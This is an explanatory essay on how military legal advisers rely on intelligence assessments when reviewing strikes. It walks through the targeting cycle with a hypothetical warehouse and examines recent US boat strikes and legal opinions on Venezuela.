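# Military lawyers' deference to intelligence assessments in targeting decisions

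## How is a strike approved, and what is the military lawyer's part in it?

Military lawyers defer to intelligence assessments when they advise on a proposed attack using the facts as intelligence staff state them, without testing whether those facts are true. These lawyers, called legal advisers, work for the military or a defence ministry and advise commanders on operations. In United States forces, they are usually officers with the title of judge advocate (JAG). An intelligence assessment is a judgment about what is true that analysts draw from incomplete evidence, often with a stated level of confidence. For example, a legal adviser who tells a commander that an attack on a rocket store would be lawful has usually relied on the intelligence staff's judgment that the building is a rocket store.

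The adviser applies the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which is the set of international rules on how parties may fight a war. Most of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but Schmitt and Widmar (2014) explain in *On Target* that both accept nearly all of its targeting rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

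Three of the rules come up in almost every legal review. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is what they believe it to be.

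Legal advisers have a role in this because Article 82 of the same Protocol requires states to make them available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level on applying the Conventions and the Protocol and on teaching them to the troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, also considers the duty part of customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states. According to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, governments decide the details. The advisers may be soldiers or civilians, and some states post them at nearly every level of command while others keep them at higher headquarters. The United States rejects much else in the Protocol but does not object to this article.

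Article 82 uses the verb "advise", and most forces seem to have taken it literally. According to the ICRC, advisers do not replace commanders, who keep both the decision and the responsibility for it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) describes the lawyer's role as support. Todd Huntley, who advised special operations forces as a Navy lawyer between 2006 and 2016, reports in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (2022) that US judge advocates neither approve targets nor hold a veto over them. Article 82 also does not specify where the adviser's facts should come from.

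### A warehouse, from nomination to assessment

Suppose an armed group is firing rockets at a coalition's bases, and the coalition's analysts come to suspect a warehouse on the edge of a town. This section follows the procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual for operations involving several armed services. A newer edition has replaced it, but officers still learn the same six-phase targeting cycle, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). Staff often carry out parts of different phases at the same time.

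In the first phase, the commander states the purpose of the attacks, which here is to stop the rocket fire. The commander also prioritizes kinds of target, sets criteria for identifying them, and decides who may validate them.

The second phase, target development, produces the description of the target that every later step depends on. Intelligence analysts and targeting officers (specialists in analysing targets and matching weapons to them) study the rocket force as a system of launchers, crews, stores and roads, and look for the parts whose loss would hurt it most. Stores look promising, and satellite images show lorries visiting the warehouse after dark. An informant has also mentioned rockets in that district. An analyst nominates the building and opens a target folder, or target package, which will hold its identification and location, the supporting intelligence, the expected civilian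 harm and the proposed weapon.

Much of the material in the folder comes from a target database, a central store of records on places, forces and equipment that might become targets. The main American one in 2018 was the Modernized Integrated Database. Each facility in such a system has an identifying number, and the database continuously copies its contents between hundreds of sites around the world so that everyone works from the same record. This means that if somebody entered the wrong function for the warehouse years ago, the error appears at every site.

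An AI decision-support system might also have prompted the nomination. Such systems use machine learning to find, describe or rank possible targets for people to decide on. One could compare new images of the town with images of known rocket stores and put the warehouse near the top of a list before any analyst had looked at it. The 2018 manual predates today's systems, and the automation it covers consists largely of databases, the links between them, and programs that model target systems or pair weapons with targets. Even so, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against relying on automation for targeting expertise. In their example, a computer passes weather data straight to a user who does not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster has looked at it, and somebody then makes a decision about risk using wrong or outdated information. An automated label on a building seems to carry the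 same risk.

Two checks follow, called vetting and validation. In vetting, the wider intelligence community reviews whether the staff have described the target's function correctly. This check is optional. Commanders ask for it where they see a high risk of mischaracterisation or where a place may serve both civilians and fighters, and the manual advises against vetting every target because the agencies could not cope. An unfavourable answer is meant to make the uncertainty plain and does not bind the commander. Validation is compulsory for every target. A board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may fight.

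The staff must also compare the warehouse with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. Jennifer O'Connor, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, explained the requirement in her speech *Applying the Law of Targeting to the Modern Battlefield* (2016). The staff must establish either that the place is not on the list or that they have specific information that it no longer merits protection, for instance because fighters have moved in. Attacking a listed place requires approval from a higher level. Places can be listed for reasons of policy as well as law, so not every attack on a listed place breaks the law, a point Germany had recorded as a reservation in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016). More important for the warehouse, a building's absence from the list shows only that nobody has registered it as protected.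 In a US joint headquarters, the intelligence directorate both develops the targets and maintains the no-strike list, with both sets of records in the same database, so the list is a less independent check than it looks.

The legal adviser has normally joined the work by this point. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, from the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, notes that the senior judge advocate sits on both the working group and the coordination board that consider targets. The adviser asks whether a rocket store is a military objective on these facts, and it plainly is.

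In the third phase, targeting officers work out which bomb, fuse and angle would destroy the building. Trained staff then estimate the civilian harm using a standard method, the collateral damage estimate, which combines intelligence about the surroundings with computer models of the weapon's effects. Suppose they conclude that a strike at night would probably kill no more than three people in the houses next door. The method has known gaps. Huntley points out that it does not account for civilians who happen to be passing through, or for secondary explosions, which is a serious omission when the building is full of rockets.

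To assess proportionality, the adviser considers whether three deaths would be excessive compared with how much destroying the rockets would reduce the enemy's fire. The adviser also considers precautions, such as whether a smaller bomb, a different hour or a warning could reduce the harm without undermining the attack. In O'Connor's example, which uses a bridge instead of a warehouse, the lawyer works through such questions with intelligence officers, engineers and weapons specialists before anyone briefs the commander. There is no formula for the decision, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out basing it on casualty figures alone. They refer targets to the Secretary of Defense or the President when expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold.

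In the fourth phase, the commander receives a draft list of targets in order of priority, with a briefing on the reasoning, and approves, rejects or changes it. In the fifth phase, the units that will carry out the strike plan their mission, and the staff keep watching the warehouse. They must confirm positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that this is a lawful target, and check that striking it still serves the commander's aim. If it becomes apparent that the building is not, or is no longer, a military objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

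Combat assessment, the sixth phase, follows the strike. Analysts first establish whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, then whether the target has stopped functioning, and they may recommend a second attack. They also assess the collateral damage. At the first stage, they count a bomb that destroys the intended building as a hit, whether the building held rockets or flour. An analyst might wonder why nothing inside exploded, but the initial assessment is about damage, and the lack of an explosion is easy to explain away.

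### Weeks or minutes

The warehouse has so far gone through deliberate targeting, in which the staff plan strikes on known targets in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations, or that the staff identify too late to include in the plan. The two differ in timing, and the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to think that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for things that move. If a drone crew sees men carrying long tubes into the warehouse this afternoon, and the commander wants it destroyed before they carry the tubes out again, the warehouse becomes a dynamic target.

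According to Huntley, deliberate strikes go through several weeks or months of vetting, and dynamic ones through hours or sometimes minutes. For dynamic strikes, the work moves from a planning board to an operations centre or a strike cell, a team on duty day and night that includes a judge advocate and most of the same specialists. The same law applies, but the commander has only the intelligence and weapons within immediate reach, and nobody has time to send for more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of rigour in both cases but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it. Huntley classes the vast majority of American targeting in the two decades before 2022 as dynamic, and the reviews of civilian casualties that he surveys found fatal mistakes more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones.

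Self-defence strikes, on people who are attacking friendly forces or showing that they are about to, leave even less time. Staff can often skip the formal collateral damage estimate, though proportionality still applies. The senior person on the ground may call for the strike, and the nearest lawyer is in the operations centre that coordinates it.

American doctrine divides a dynamic strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Positive identification is part of the fix step. The check against the law and the rules of engagement is part of the target step, and it starts with a target that the staff have already identified, characterised and located. Crews and staff can run steps in parallel when they are in a hurry, but the legal check still depends on the identification, because nobody can judge whether an attack is lawful without some account of what is being attacked.

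### Whose description?

That statement is usually an inference. A satellite can show the warehouse's walls, its roof and the lorries outside, but the claim that it stores rockets is about its function. The US Air Force concedes that staff usually cannot observe a target's function directly and may need speculation, along with a good deal of deduction and induction, to reach a plausible conclusion. That conclusion may reach the legal adviser as a single line in the folder.

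In O'Connor's bridge example, the audience was to assume that the commander's staff had "already determined" that the enemy was using the bridge, or planned to use it, for military purposes. The lawyer's analysis started from that finding. Legal advisers can ask the analysts questions, and some do. But they did not collect the images or recruit the informant, and Huntley thinks they should not substitute their own opinion for the specialist's.

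Suppose the warehouse holds flour. It contributes nothing to military action, and destroying it offers no military advantage to weigh against the three deaths next door. The adviser may have stated every rule correctly and applied each one carefully, but the advice is still wrong about the building because it relied on someone else's description of the target.

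## Why do military lawyers take the facts from intelligence staff?

Article 82 does not specify where the adviser's facts should come from, so taking them from intelligence staff is a convention. The history of lawyers' involvement in targeting partly explains it. Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel for the book *The War Lawyers* (2020), which concentrates on the United States and Israel. Jones summarises the history in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*. In the Second World War, one American judge advocate described the lawyers as "part of the overhead". In Vietnam, they were literally locked out of the rooms where officers made targeting decisions.

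The change began with the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American troops killed more than 300 civilians. An Army investigation partly blamed poor training in the laws of war, and the Department of Defense responded with a Law of War Program, under which lawyers drafted rules of engagement and taught the law. In the decades after Vietnam, lawyers often told commanders that actions they had assumed were illegal were allowed. Lawyers first reviewed air targets systematically in the Gulf War of 1990–91. They seem to have joined as specialists in the rules, in a process where other people already supplied the facts.

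The most obvious reason the arrangement has lasted is that analysts have expertise that a law degree does little to teach. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss (2025), an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, describes what each kind of source can and cannot establish. An intercepted conversation reveals at best what the speaker believes. Analysts therefore combine sources. A suspected radar signal may lead them to photograph the same coordinates, and the photograph may confirm the radar and also show a block of flats beside it. American analysts work to nine written standards, which include describing the quality of their sources, separating information from assumption and considering alternative explanations.

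Secrecy is another reason. Agencies protect informants and interception methods by restricting access by compartment, so even someone with a high security clearance needs specific permission to learn about a given source. An adviser may read that an informant reported rockets without learning who the informant is or how they know. But secrecy probably explains less than one might expect, because Jones found that today's advisers have unprecedented access to classified material, and government lawyers elsewhere sometimes see very sensitive intelligence. For example, the U.S. government (2026) told a court that a Justice Department opinion on strikes against suspected drug boats contains intelligence sources and methods.

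Military lawyers also take the facts from intelligence staff because they have little time. At a special operations headquarters in Baghdad during the war against Islamic State, the lawyers, the controllers who direct aircraft onto targets and the other staff whose approval was needed each had a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. The commander authorised the strike once every paddle was green, and an official who worked there told Jones that the process sometimes took seconds. About 85 per cent of the targets in that campaign were dynamic. In *Airpower, Law and the Warfighter's Perspective*, Deptula (2023), a retired US Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, expects even less time in a large war. He puts the 1991 campaign at about 40,000 aimpoints and a war with China over Taiwan at 100,000 or more.

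The convention also fits the commander's responsibility for the decision. Hvylya's *The ultimate lawyer is the commander* cites a former American commander, quoted in The Economist, who said that a lawyer explains the consequences of a strike but does not forbid it. On this view, the commander combines the law from one adviser with the facts from another. If the lawyer also ruled on the facts, the commander would have two accounts of the same target, and it would be less clear who was responsible for a mistake.

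Finally, lawyers are used to taking the facts from their clients in ordinary practice. A tax lawyer advising on a sale usually assumes that it took place on the terms the client describes. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department whose opinions bind the executive branch, likewise describes its work as advice "on questions of law" in *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions*.

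### What happens to the "if"

Legal advice on stated facts is conditional. In the warehouse case, the adviser is in effect telling the commander, "If the building is a rocket store, the strike is lawful." That advice is correct even if the warehouse holds flour. To conclude that the strike is lawful, the commander also needs the premise that the building is a rocket store, which only the analysts have supplied. If they think it is 70 per cent likely, good legal work doesn't make it more likely.

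As Voss explains, the law requires the decision-maker to be reasonably certain of the assessment, so an honest mistake need not be a violation. The commander must therefore be reasonably certain, on adequate evidence, that a building is a rocket store, for example. This makes it harder for a lawyer to treat the adequacy of the evidence as someone else's responsibility.

The condition in the lawyer's advice can get lost in ordinary paperwork. Suppose the analyst writes that the warehouse "probably" stores rockets. Under the American standards, that word can mean a likelihood as low as 55 per cent. The adviser writes: "Based on the assessment that the building stores rockets, no legal objection." This keeps the condition but drops "probably". An officer compiling the target list copies only the last three words, and another ticks a box marked "legal review complete". Nobody has written anything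 false, but the commander now sees one tick for identification and one for law, as though two offices had each cleared the building.

This example is invented, but real legal advice can be just as brief. In *In good faith* (2021), Jones cites a case in which the words "No legal objection" were enough to give an air strike its final go-ahead. A green paddle cannot convey a condition. Commanders may also read more into the answer than the lawyer meant. Advisers from both countries told Jones that commanders asked them "can we go ahead?", as if asking permission, and one adviser felt more like a chaplain because so many commanders came looking for absolution.

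A longer legal opinion, unlike a ticked box, can show that its conclusion depends on the facts supplied and where those facts are weak. On 23 December 2025, the Office of Legal Counsel gave its opinion on a proposed operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department released a redacted version in January 2026, as Pompilio (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*. The opinion addressed the President's power to order the operation rather than the status of a single building, but the lawyers also relied on other people's facts and were unusually open about it. They tied their conclusion to "how the facts were briefed to us on December 22, 2025", in a passage quoted by the American broadcaster KEYT. They described the intelligence linking Maduro to an armed conflict with the United States as "somewhat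 contradictory" and recorded that nobody had given them intelligence of an imminent attack with certain weapons. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* collects these and several other concessions.

Some of the facts on which the legal conclusions depend are not public. The Office of Legal Counsel begins *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025) by adopting the analysis of its earlier opinions on the campaign against drug cartels and assuming that the reader knows the "underlying factual bases". Those earlier opinions probably include the one on the boat strikes. According to a New York Times report relayed in Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memo justifying Trump's lethal boat strikes*, that opinion begins with a long recitation of claims submitted to the office. Few people can check those claims. The U.S.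 government (2026) told the court that the executive branch keeps four physical copies of the opinion, one of them at the Department of Defense. The American Civil Liberties Union, which is suing for the opinion's release, notes in *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* that officials publicly assert that the strikes are on "firm legal ground".

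A shorter document can also state its assumptions. Daniel Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, drafted a mock review of the first boat strike. *Hypothetical Legal Review of Narcotrafficking Strikes* describes the review's format as representative of the advice judge advocates give commanders. The review relies on public facts and on assumptions that Maurer labels as assumptions.

Stating a condition helps only if somebody checks whether it holds. The Venezuela operation went ahead despite the weaknesses its lawyers had recorded, and the Just Security analysis criticizes them for leaving the decisive findings to the President. A critic in Lawfare called part of the opinion "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Conditional advice in general seems to risk the same indifference, because the writer can be right whatever the facts are.

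### Acceptance, questioning and re-examination

"Deference" can describe different kinds of behaviour. In acceptance, the adviser takes the analysts' label "rocket store" as given and applies the law to it. In questioning, the adviser asks whether the evidence is sufficient, current and consistent, but the analysts still give the answers. The adviser might ask how old the latest image is, whether the informant is the only source for the rockets, and whether lorries arriving after dark would fit a flour merchant just as well. In re-examination, the adviser studies the images or intercepts personally and forms an independent view of what the building is.

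Defenders of the convention that lawyers take the facts from intelligence staff mostly object to lawyers re-examining those facts. Huntley warns lawyers against substituting their own opinions for a specialist's, but Huntley's own practice was to ask questions. Deptula argues that a major war will not allow "exquisite, centralized analysis" of every target, which is an objection to slow, elaborate review more than to a few questions.

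Critics mostly object to accepting intelligence assessments without questioning them. Voss worries that decision-makers who do not understand intelligence will place too much weight on vague or incorrect analysis. Voss wants them to ask how accurate a piece of intelligence is, what that judgment rests on and what else could explain it, but does not propose that lawyers interpret satellite images. The Air Force JAG Corps' *The JAG in the Arena* quotes a related warning that lawyers who lack presence and persuasion will contribute only where a legal review is required, and then as "a last stop on the bus route".

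So the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Most of them could accept legal advisers questioning intelligence assessments. They still disagree about how searching the questions should be, whether an adviser must ask them when nobody has raised a doubt, and what should happen when the answers are poor.

Military lawyers have also come close to re-examining the evidence themselves. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, according to the US Army page *International military operations*, Army lawyers examined detailed pictures of each potential target and its surroundings, then drew up a preliminary legal analysis and a list of questions for discussion. They may not have been trying to identify the buildings afresh.

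### Does the argument for the convention work?

The best case for acceptance, the strongest form of deference, runs roughly as follows:

1. Analysts are better able than lawyers to judge whether the warehouse stores rockets.
2. Other specialists have already checked the analysts' judgment.
3. The lawyer has too little access and time to add a useful check.
4. The commander, and not the lawyer, answers for the decision.
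5. Therefore, the lawyer should advise on the assessment as given.

Premise 1 is true, but the conclusion follows only if people who could not have produced a judgment also cannot usefully test it. Courts assume the opposite. Judges with no medical training weigh doctors' evidence, and lawyers learn to find the gaps in it. Lawyers should also be good at spotting some of the gaps in intelligence. Voss points out that the Department of Defense acknowledged in 2022 that operations and intelligence staff use different standards for expressing certainty. An adviser with no skill in interpreting images can still ask whether the commander knows that "probable" may mean 55 per cent, and whether that amounts to reasonable certainty.

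The comparison with courts is limited, however, because a court can hear an opposing expert, whereas a military lawyer usually hears from one analyst or one team. Voss gives the example of a poor image in which a large civilian van could be mistaken for a missile support vehicle. An analyst who is confident in that mistake may simply repeat it when the lawyer asks questions.

Premise 2 is weaker. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, a target must be vetted before intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency approve it, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 manual lets commanders choose which targets to send for vetting. The adviser also cannot assume that every analyst has met the nine standards. In its defence act for 2023, Congress ordered five years of annual training in the standards, and Voss presumes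 it did so because analysts were not applying them well enough. Intelligence from a partner force may not follow them at all.

Each office may also rely too much on the other. An analyst with doubts may send a marginal target forward, expecting the lawyers to stop it if the evidence is too weak, while the lawyer approves it, assuming the analysts would not have sent forward a weak case. Suppose that two checks would each catch half of all misidentified buildings. If they work independently, a quarter of the errors get through. If the second office simply trusts the first, half get through, although the file shows two approvals either way.

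Premise 3 holds for some strikes and not others. Advisers told Jones that they were "fact happy" about planned targets, meaning that they had high confidence in the intelligence, but many acknowledged serious gaps in the intelligence on dynamic targets. Lack of time is a fair reason to accept an assessment when the commander is waiting for staff to clear a strike, but not when the target has been on file for weeks. Yet advisers seem to feel the least need to ask about planned targets. Their confidence may well be justified, because planned targets usually do have better intelligence behind them, but advisers who have not asked are also taking the quality of that intelligence on trust.

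Premise 4 establishes who decides, but not who should check. It also weakens the comparison with ordinary legal practice. A client selling a house usually knows the facts and suffers if they are wrong. A commander is typically passing on an analyst's judgment about a building neither has entered, and the family next door suffers much of the harm if that judgment is wrong.

The argument therefore gives lawyers good reason to leave re-examination to analysts, and to accept more on trust when a decision is needed within minutes, but it does not justify accepting the facts unquestioned when there is time to ask. A lawyer who questions the facts still leaves the decision to the commander. In a case from Afghanistan in Jones's book, a legal adviser made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present.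 The commander disregarded the advice, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians.

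## Which targeting judgments are questions of fact, and which of law?

Leaving the facts to intelligence staff and the law to lawyers works only if people can tell the two apart. This is hard because a short statement about a target often combines an observation, an inference and a legal category. An observation is what a camera, receiver or person recorded, such as lorries outside a warehouse after dark. An inference is what analysts conclude from observations, such as that the warehouse holds rockets. A legal category is a class of people or things that the law treats in a particular way, such as military objectives. This table lists statements in order of how hard they are to separate into these parts, starting with the easiest.

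| Statement | Observation | Inference | Legal category |
|---|---|---|---|
| This building is at these coordinates | An image with position data | This is the building the other intelligence describes | None directly |
| This building stores weapons | Lorries at night, an informant's report | Rockets are inside now | Military objective |
| This man is a member of an armed group | Phone calls, visits, a rifle | He belongs to the group and has some role in it | A person whom the law allows forces to attack |
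| This boat belongs to an affiliate of an enemy organisation | A fast boat on a certain route, intercepted messages | Somebody aboard works with a cartel | Party to an armed conflict; lawful target |

In principle, analysts are responsible for observations and inferences, while the lawyer decides the target's legal category. In practice, an analyst's label often determines that category before the lawyer sees the file.

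### Buildings

Analysts give a building's coordinates as the latitude, longitude and elevation of a point, with a margin of error, so that a weapon can steer to it. A lawyer has nothing to add to the measurement but needs to know the size of the error, because any houses within it belong in the proportionality assessment. The lawyer also needs to know how the analysts established that the building at that point is the one their other intelligence describes. Voss cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. None of the databases staff used to verify targets had the embassy's correct location, so checking the target against them could not have revealed the mistake.

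Whether a building stores weapons is harder to judge, partly because the answer can change. Suppose an informant saw men carry rockets into a warehouse three weeks ago, and analysts infer that the rockets are still there. The report's age affects both the strength of the evidence and the legal analysis, because a warehouse that has since been emptied may no longer be a military objective.

The warehouse may still qualify as a military objective after the rockets have gone. The treaty definition covers objects that contribute to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and military manuals read "purpose" as intended future use. A lawyer who learns that the rockets have gone must ask what the group plans to do with the warehouse next. Answering that requires another, harder inference, because images do not show intentions. Voss recommends that staff review approved targets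 at reasonable intervals, and whenever new information arrives, to see whether the enemy still uses them.

"Weapons" is not a legal category either. The lawyer needs to know whose weapons they are and what they are for, since a shop that sells hunting rifles also stores weapons. Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a military objective. Suppose the warehouse holds goods that the group sells to pay its fighters. Voss notes that the United States counts "war-sustaining" objects as military objectives, an interpretation that many lawyers elsewhere reject. An analyst's label of "enemy logistics facility" may be accurate, but its reader would not know that the lawfulness of the strike depends on a contested reading of the law.

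### People

Analysts cannot directly observe a man's membership of an armed group, so they infer it from evidence such as recordings of his calls, sightings of him at a commander's house and an informant's word.

Membership in an armed group has no settled legal meaning, and Voss acknowledges disagreement about which members are lawful targets. The ICRC would limit the category to people whose continuing function is to fight, which excludes the group's cook, while the American position includes more people. The lawyer therefore needs to know what the analyst meant by "member", since the man might plant bombs or only draw a wage. An analyst who writes only "member" has applied either a legal test or some other test that the lawyer has not seen. If software scores people for likely membership, whoever sets the threshold is partly deciding what membership means.

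The lawyer also needs to know what else could explain the evidence. Voss suggests that staff work out which other identifications would fit, then look for intelligence that would support or refute them. A man who visits a commander every Thursday could be a deputy or a doctor. The lawyer doesn't have to decide which, but can ask what the analysts would expect to see if he were a doctor and whether anyone has looked for it. A former military lawyer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* said that forces in Afghanistan could not target a man merely for driving a certain type of vehicle. They needed evidence that he belonged to the Taliban or another designated group.

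Source reliability matters for a similar reason. Analysts grade informants, but the lawyer needs to know whether an informant saw the man fight or only heard that he had, and whether two reports that seem to agree came from the same person. If the identification depends on one untested source, the commander should know that before deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

### How "probably" becomes a fact

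American analysts express uncertainty in two ways. Terms such as "likely" or "probable" give the chance that something is true, while a confidence level, such as "high confidence", describes how sure the analysts are of their judgment. Voss warns that analysts sometimes mix the two. An analyst with several good sources can be highly confident that a building is only likely to hold rockets, which may mean a chance of just 55 per cent. A commander who hears "high confidence" and "rocket store" will probably assume much better odds. The lawyer needs both measures, because a high likelihood based on thin evidence can change with the next report.

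Analysts can also understate their doubt when a conclusion depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose the case against the warehouse requires that the informant is honest, that the informant meant this warehouse, and that the rockets are still inside. If each is 80 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. People find this hard to calculate in their heads. Voss draws on Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* to describe a "best guess" strategy, in which analysts either fully accept or fully reject uncertain evidence. An analyst who does this will assume that the informant is honest and meant this warehouse, then report 80 per cent, which is the probability of the last step alone. Analysts also seldom lower their confidence to account for missing evidence, and knowing about these habits is not enough to correct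 them.

Ordinary editing can remove any remaining expression of doubt, as when "probably" dropped out of the warehouse paperwork. Target lists also need short titles, so people soon call the building "the rocket store". Keeping the word "assessed" in a summary doesn't help much, because it shows that someone made a judgment but not who made it or how confident they were.

The Office of Legal Counsel used the word this way in its opinion on Venezuela, which said that Maduro "has been assessed" to be among the people running a trafficking network and "could be described as its de facto leader". Just Security asks who made that assessment. The office's lawyers conceded that the intelligence agencies had trouble corroborating reports that Maduro personally directed the trafficking. They cited two Drug Enforcement Administration reports. Neither listed Maduro among the network's important members,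 and one named somebody else as its leader.

Staff may also state a factual judgment in legal terms. Anyone who announces positive identification, for example, has already concluded that the target is lawful. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, the officer with authority to approve a strike on a car was told that the strike cell was "beyond reasonably certain" that the car matched the threat they were tracking. The driver was an aid worker. Reasonable certainty is the standard that the evidence has to meet, so the strike cell was both describing the intelligence and judging that it met the standard, and that second judgment is partly the lawyer's to make.

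### Boats and "affiliates"

Since 2 September 2025, American forces have been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the Trump administration accuses of smuggling drugs. *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for WOLA, an advocacy group that wants the strikes to stop, counts 63 attacks and 221 deaths by 14 July 2026. To call such a boat a lawful target, the government needs three things, each of which mixes fact with law: an armed conflict, an organisation that is a party to it, and a good enough link between that organisation and the boat.

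In a notice to Congress on 2 October 2025, quoted by the ACLU (2025), the Trump administration stated that the President had "determined" that drug cartels designated as terrorist organisations are also "non-state armed groups" whose actions amount to an armed attack. The secret Office of Legal Counsel opinion on the boat strikes reportedly treats the drugs as lawful military targets because selling them earns money for groups at war with the United States. In a statement carried by The Intercept (2025), the Justice Department says the strikes comply with the law of armed conflict. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has praised the intelligence and legal work behind them, saying it ensures that every boat is tied to a designated terrorist organisation.

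Much depends on how close a person's tie to a designated group must be. In an account that Isacson and Walsh cite, the Washington Post reported that the military's order for the campaign requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members of a designated group or affiliated with one, but does not require positive identification of any individual. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* reports that Pentagon briefers gave a similar explanation to officials, who described the affiliate label as "quite broad."

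Soldiers rarely know the names of the enemy soldiers they shoot at, and a former military lawyer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that forces need not know their targets' names here either, as long as the intelligence shows that the targets are legitimate combatants. But "affiliate" is not a category in the law of armed conflict, so a man may meet the analysts' criteria for an affiliate and still be a civilian whom nobody may attack. The lawyer needs to know what the man does for the group, which the label does not specify.

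Accounts of classified briefings suggest that the military relies heavily on the label "affiliate". An official told Congress that only one of the 11 people killed in the first strike counted as a member of a designated group, and that the other 10 were affiliates. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who opposes the administration, came away from a briefing with the understanding that an affiliate could be "as much as three hops away" from a known member. If each person deals regularly with 20 others and their circles do not overlap, 8,000 people are three hops from a single member. Real circles do overlap, so the real number would be smaller, but the example shows how quickly the number of people covered can grow with each hop. Pentagon officials claimed to know the identities of everyone aboard the first boat, while the ACLU cites reports that the department could not confirm them. According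 to Senator Mark Warner, the military did not know who everyone was on many of the later boats.

The evidence about cargo is also mixed. The acting head of the Coast Guard told the Senate that one in five of the suspected smuggling vessels it stopped over 13 months in 2024 and 2025 had no contraband aboard. Isacson and Walsh treat this as a measure of how accurate the intelligence is, but it is a rough one, since the military may choose targets for strikes more carefully and some crews may have thrown their cargo overboard. The targeting criteria raise a more serious problem. Senator Tim Kaine disclosed in June 2026 that there were three criteria, which he could not name, and that evidence of narcotics on the boat was not one of them. This contradicts an earlier Washington Post report that listed the presence of drugs among the factors. If Kaine is right, the criteria are also hard to reconcile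 with the administration's own theory that the drugs are the military objective, because a lawyer who accepts that theory needs above all to know whether there are drugs on the boat.

Some of the boats probably did carry drugs, which supports part of the administration's case. The Associated Press interviewed people who knew nine of the dead, all from one Venezuelan town. Most of the nine were on their first or second trip crewing smuggling boats, for at least $500 each, and one was a well-known local crime boss. The tie to an enemy organisation looks weaker. A specialist in organised crime told the Washington Post that local gangs controlled smuggling in that part of Venezuela and had driven out Tren de Aragua, one of the designated groups.

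The administration's lawyers might answer that carrying the drugs is enough to make someone a lawful target, whichever gang arranged the trip. In the Venezuela opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel counted "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as direct participation in hostilities, during which civilians lose their protection from attack. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* rejects that reading. An analyst's report that a man was carrying a cartel's cocaine would settle his legal status only if the office's reading were right; otherwise he would keep his civilian protection even if the report were accurate. In either case, the trip must still be made for a group with which the United States is at war.

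Whether there is a war is also a mixed question. International courts ask how organised the group is and how intense the fighting has been, and, as Just Security explains, crime alone does not qualify, however violent. The Department of Defense accepts the same criteria in its manual. They require evidence about command structures and armed clashes, which a presidential determination does not supply. The New York Times, quoted by Goddard (2025) in *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump’s Claims*, reported that the opinion's premise of an armed conflict "derives heavily" from the White House's own assertions. The Independent dropped that qualifier and described the justification as based "entirely" on Donald Trump's assertions. "Entirely" may be too strong, because the opinion reportedly has an annex of findings from the intelligence agencies. The opinion also comes with a secret list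 of groups, and people familiar with it told the broadcaster KVIA that the list is longer than the public list of terrorist organisations.

A legal adviser in the operations room decides little of this. A retired senior Air Force lawyer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that designating terrorists is a policy matter and that military lawyers would have very little input. Former military lawyers said that the Pentagon generally treats Office of Legal Counsel opinions as settled law. The adviser therefore receives the existence of the war as a legal conclusion, even though it depends on disputed facts. The crew's affiliation reaches the adviser as a fact, although it is being used in place of a legal category.

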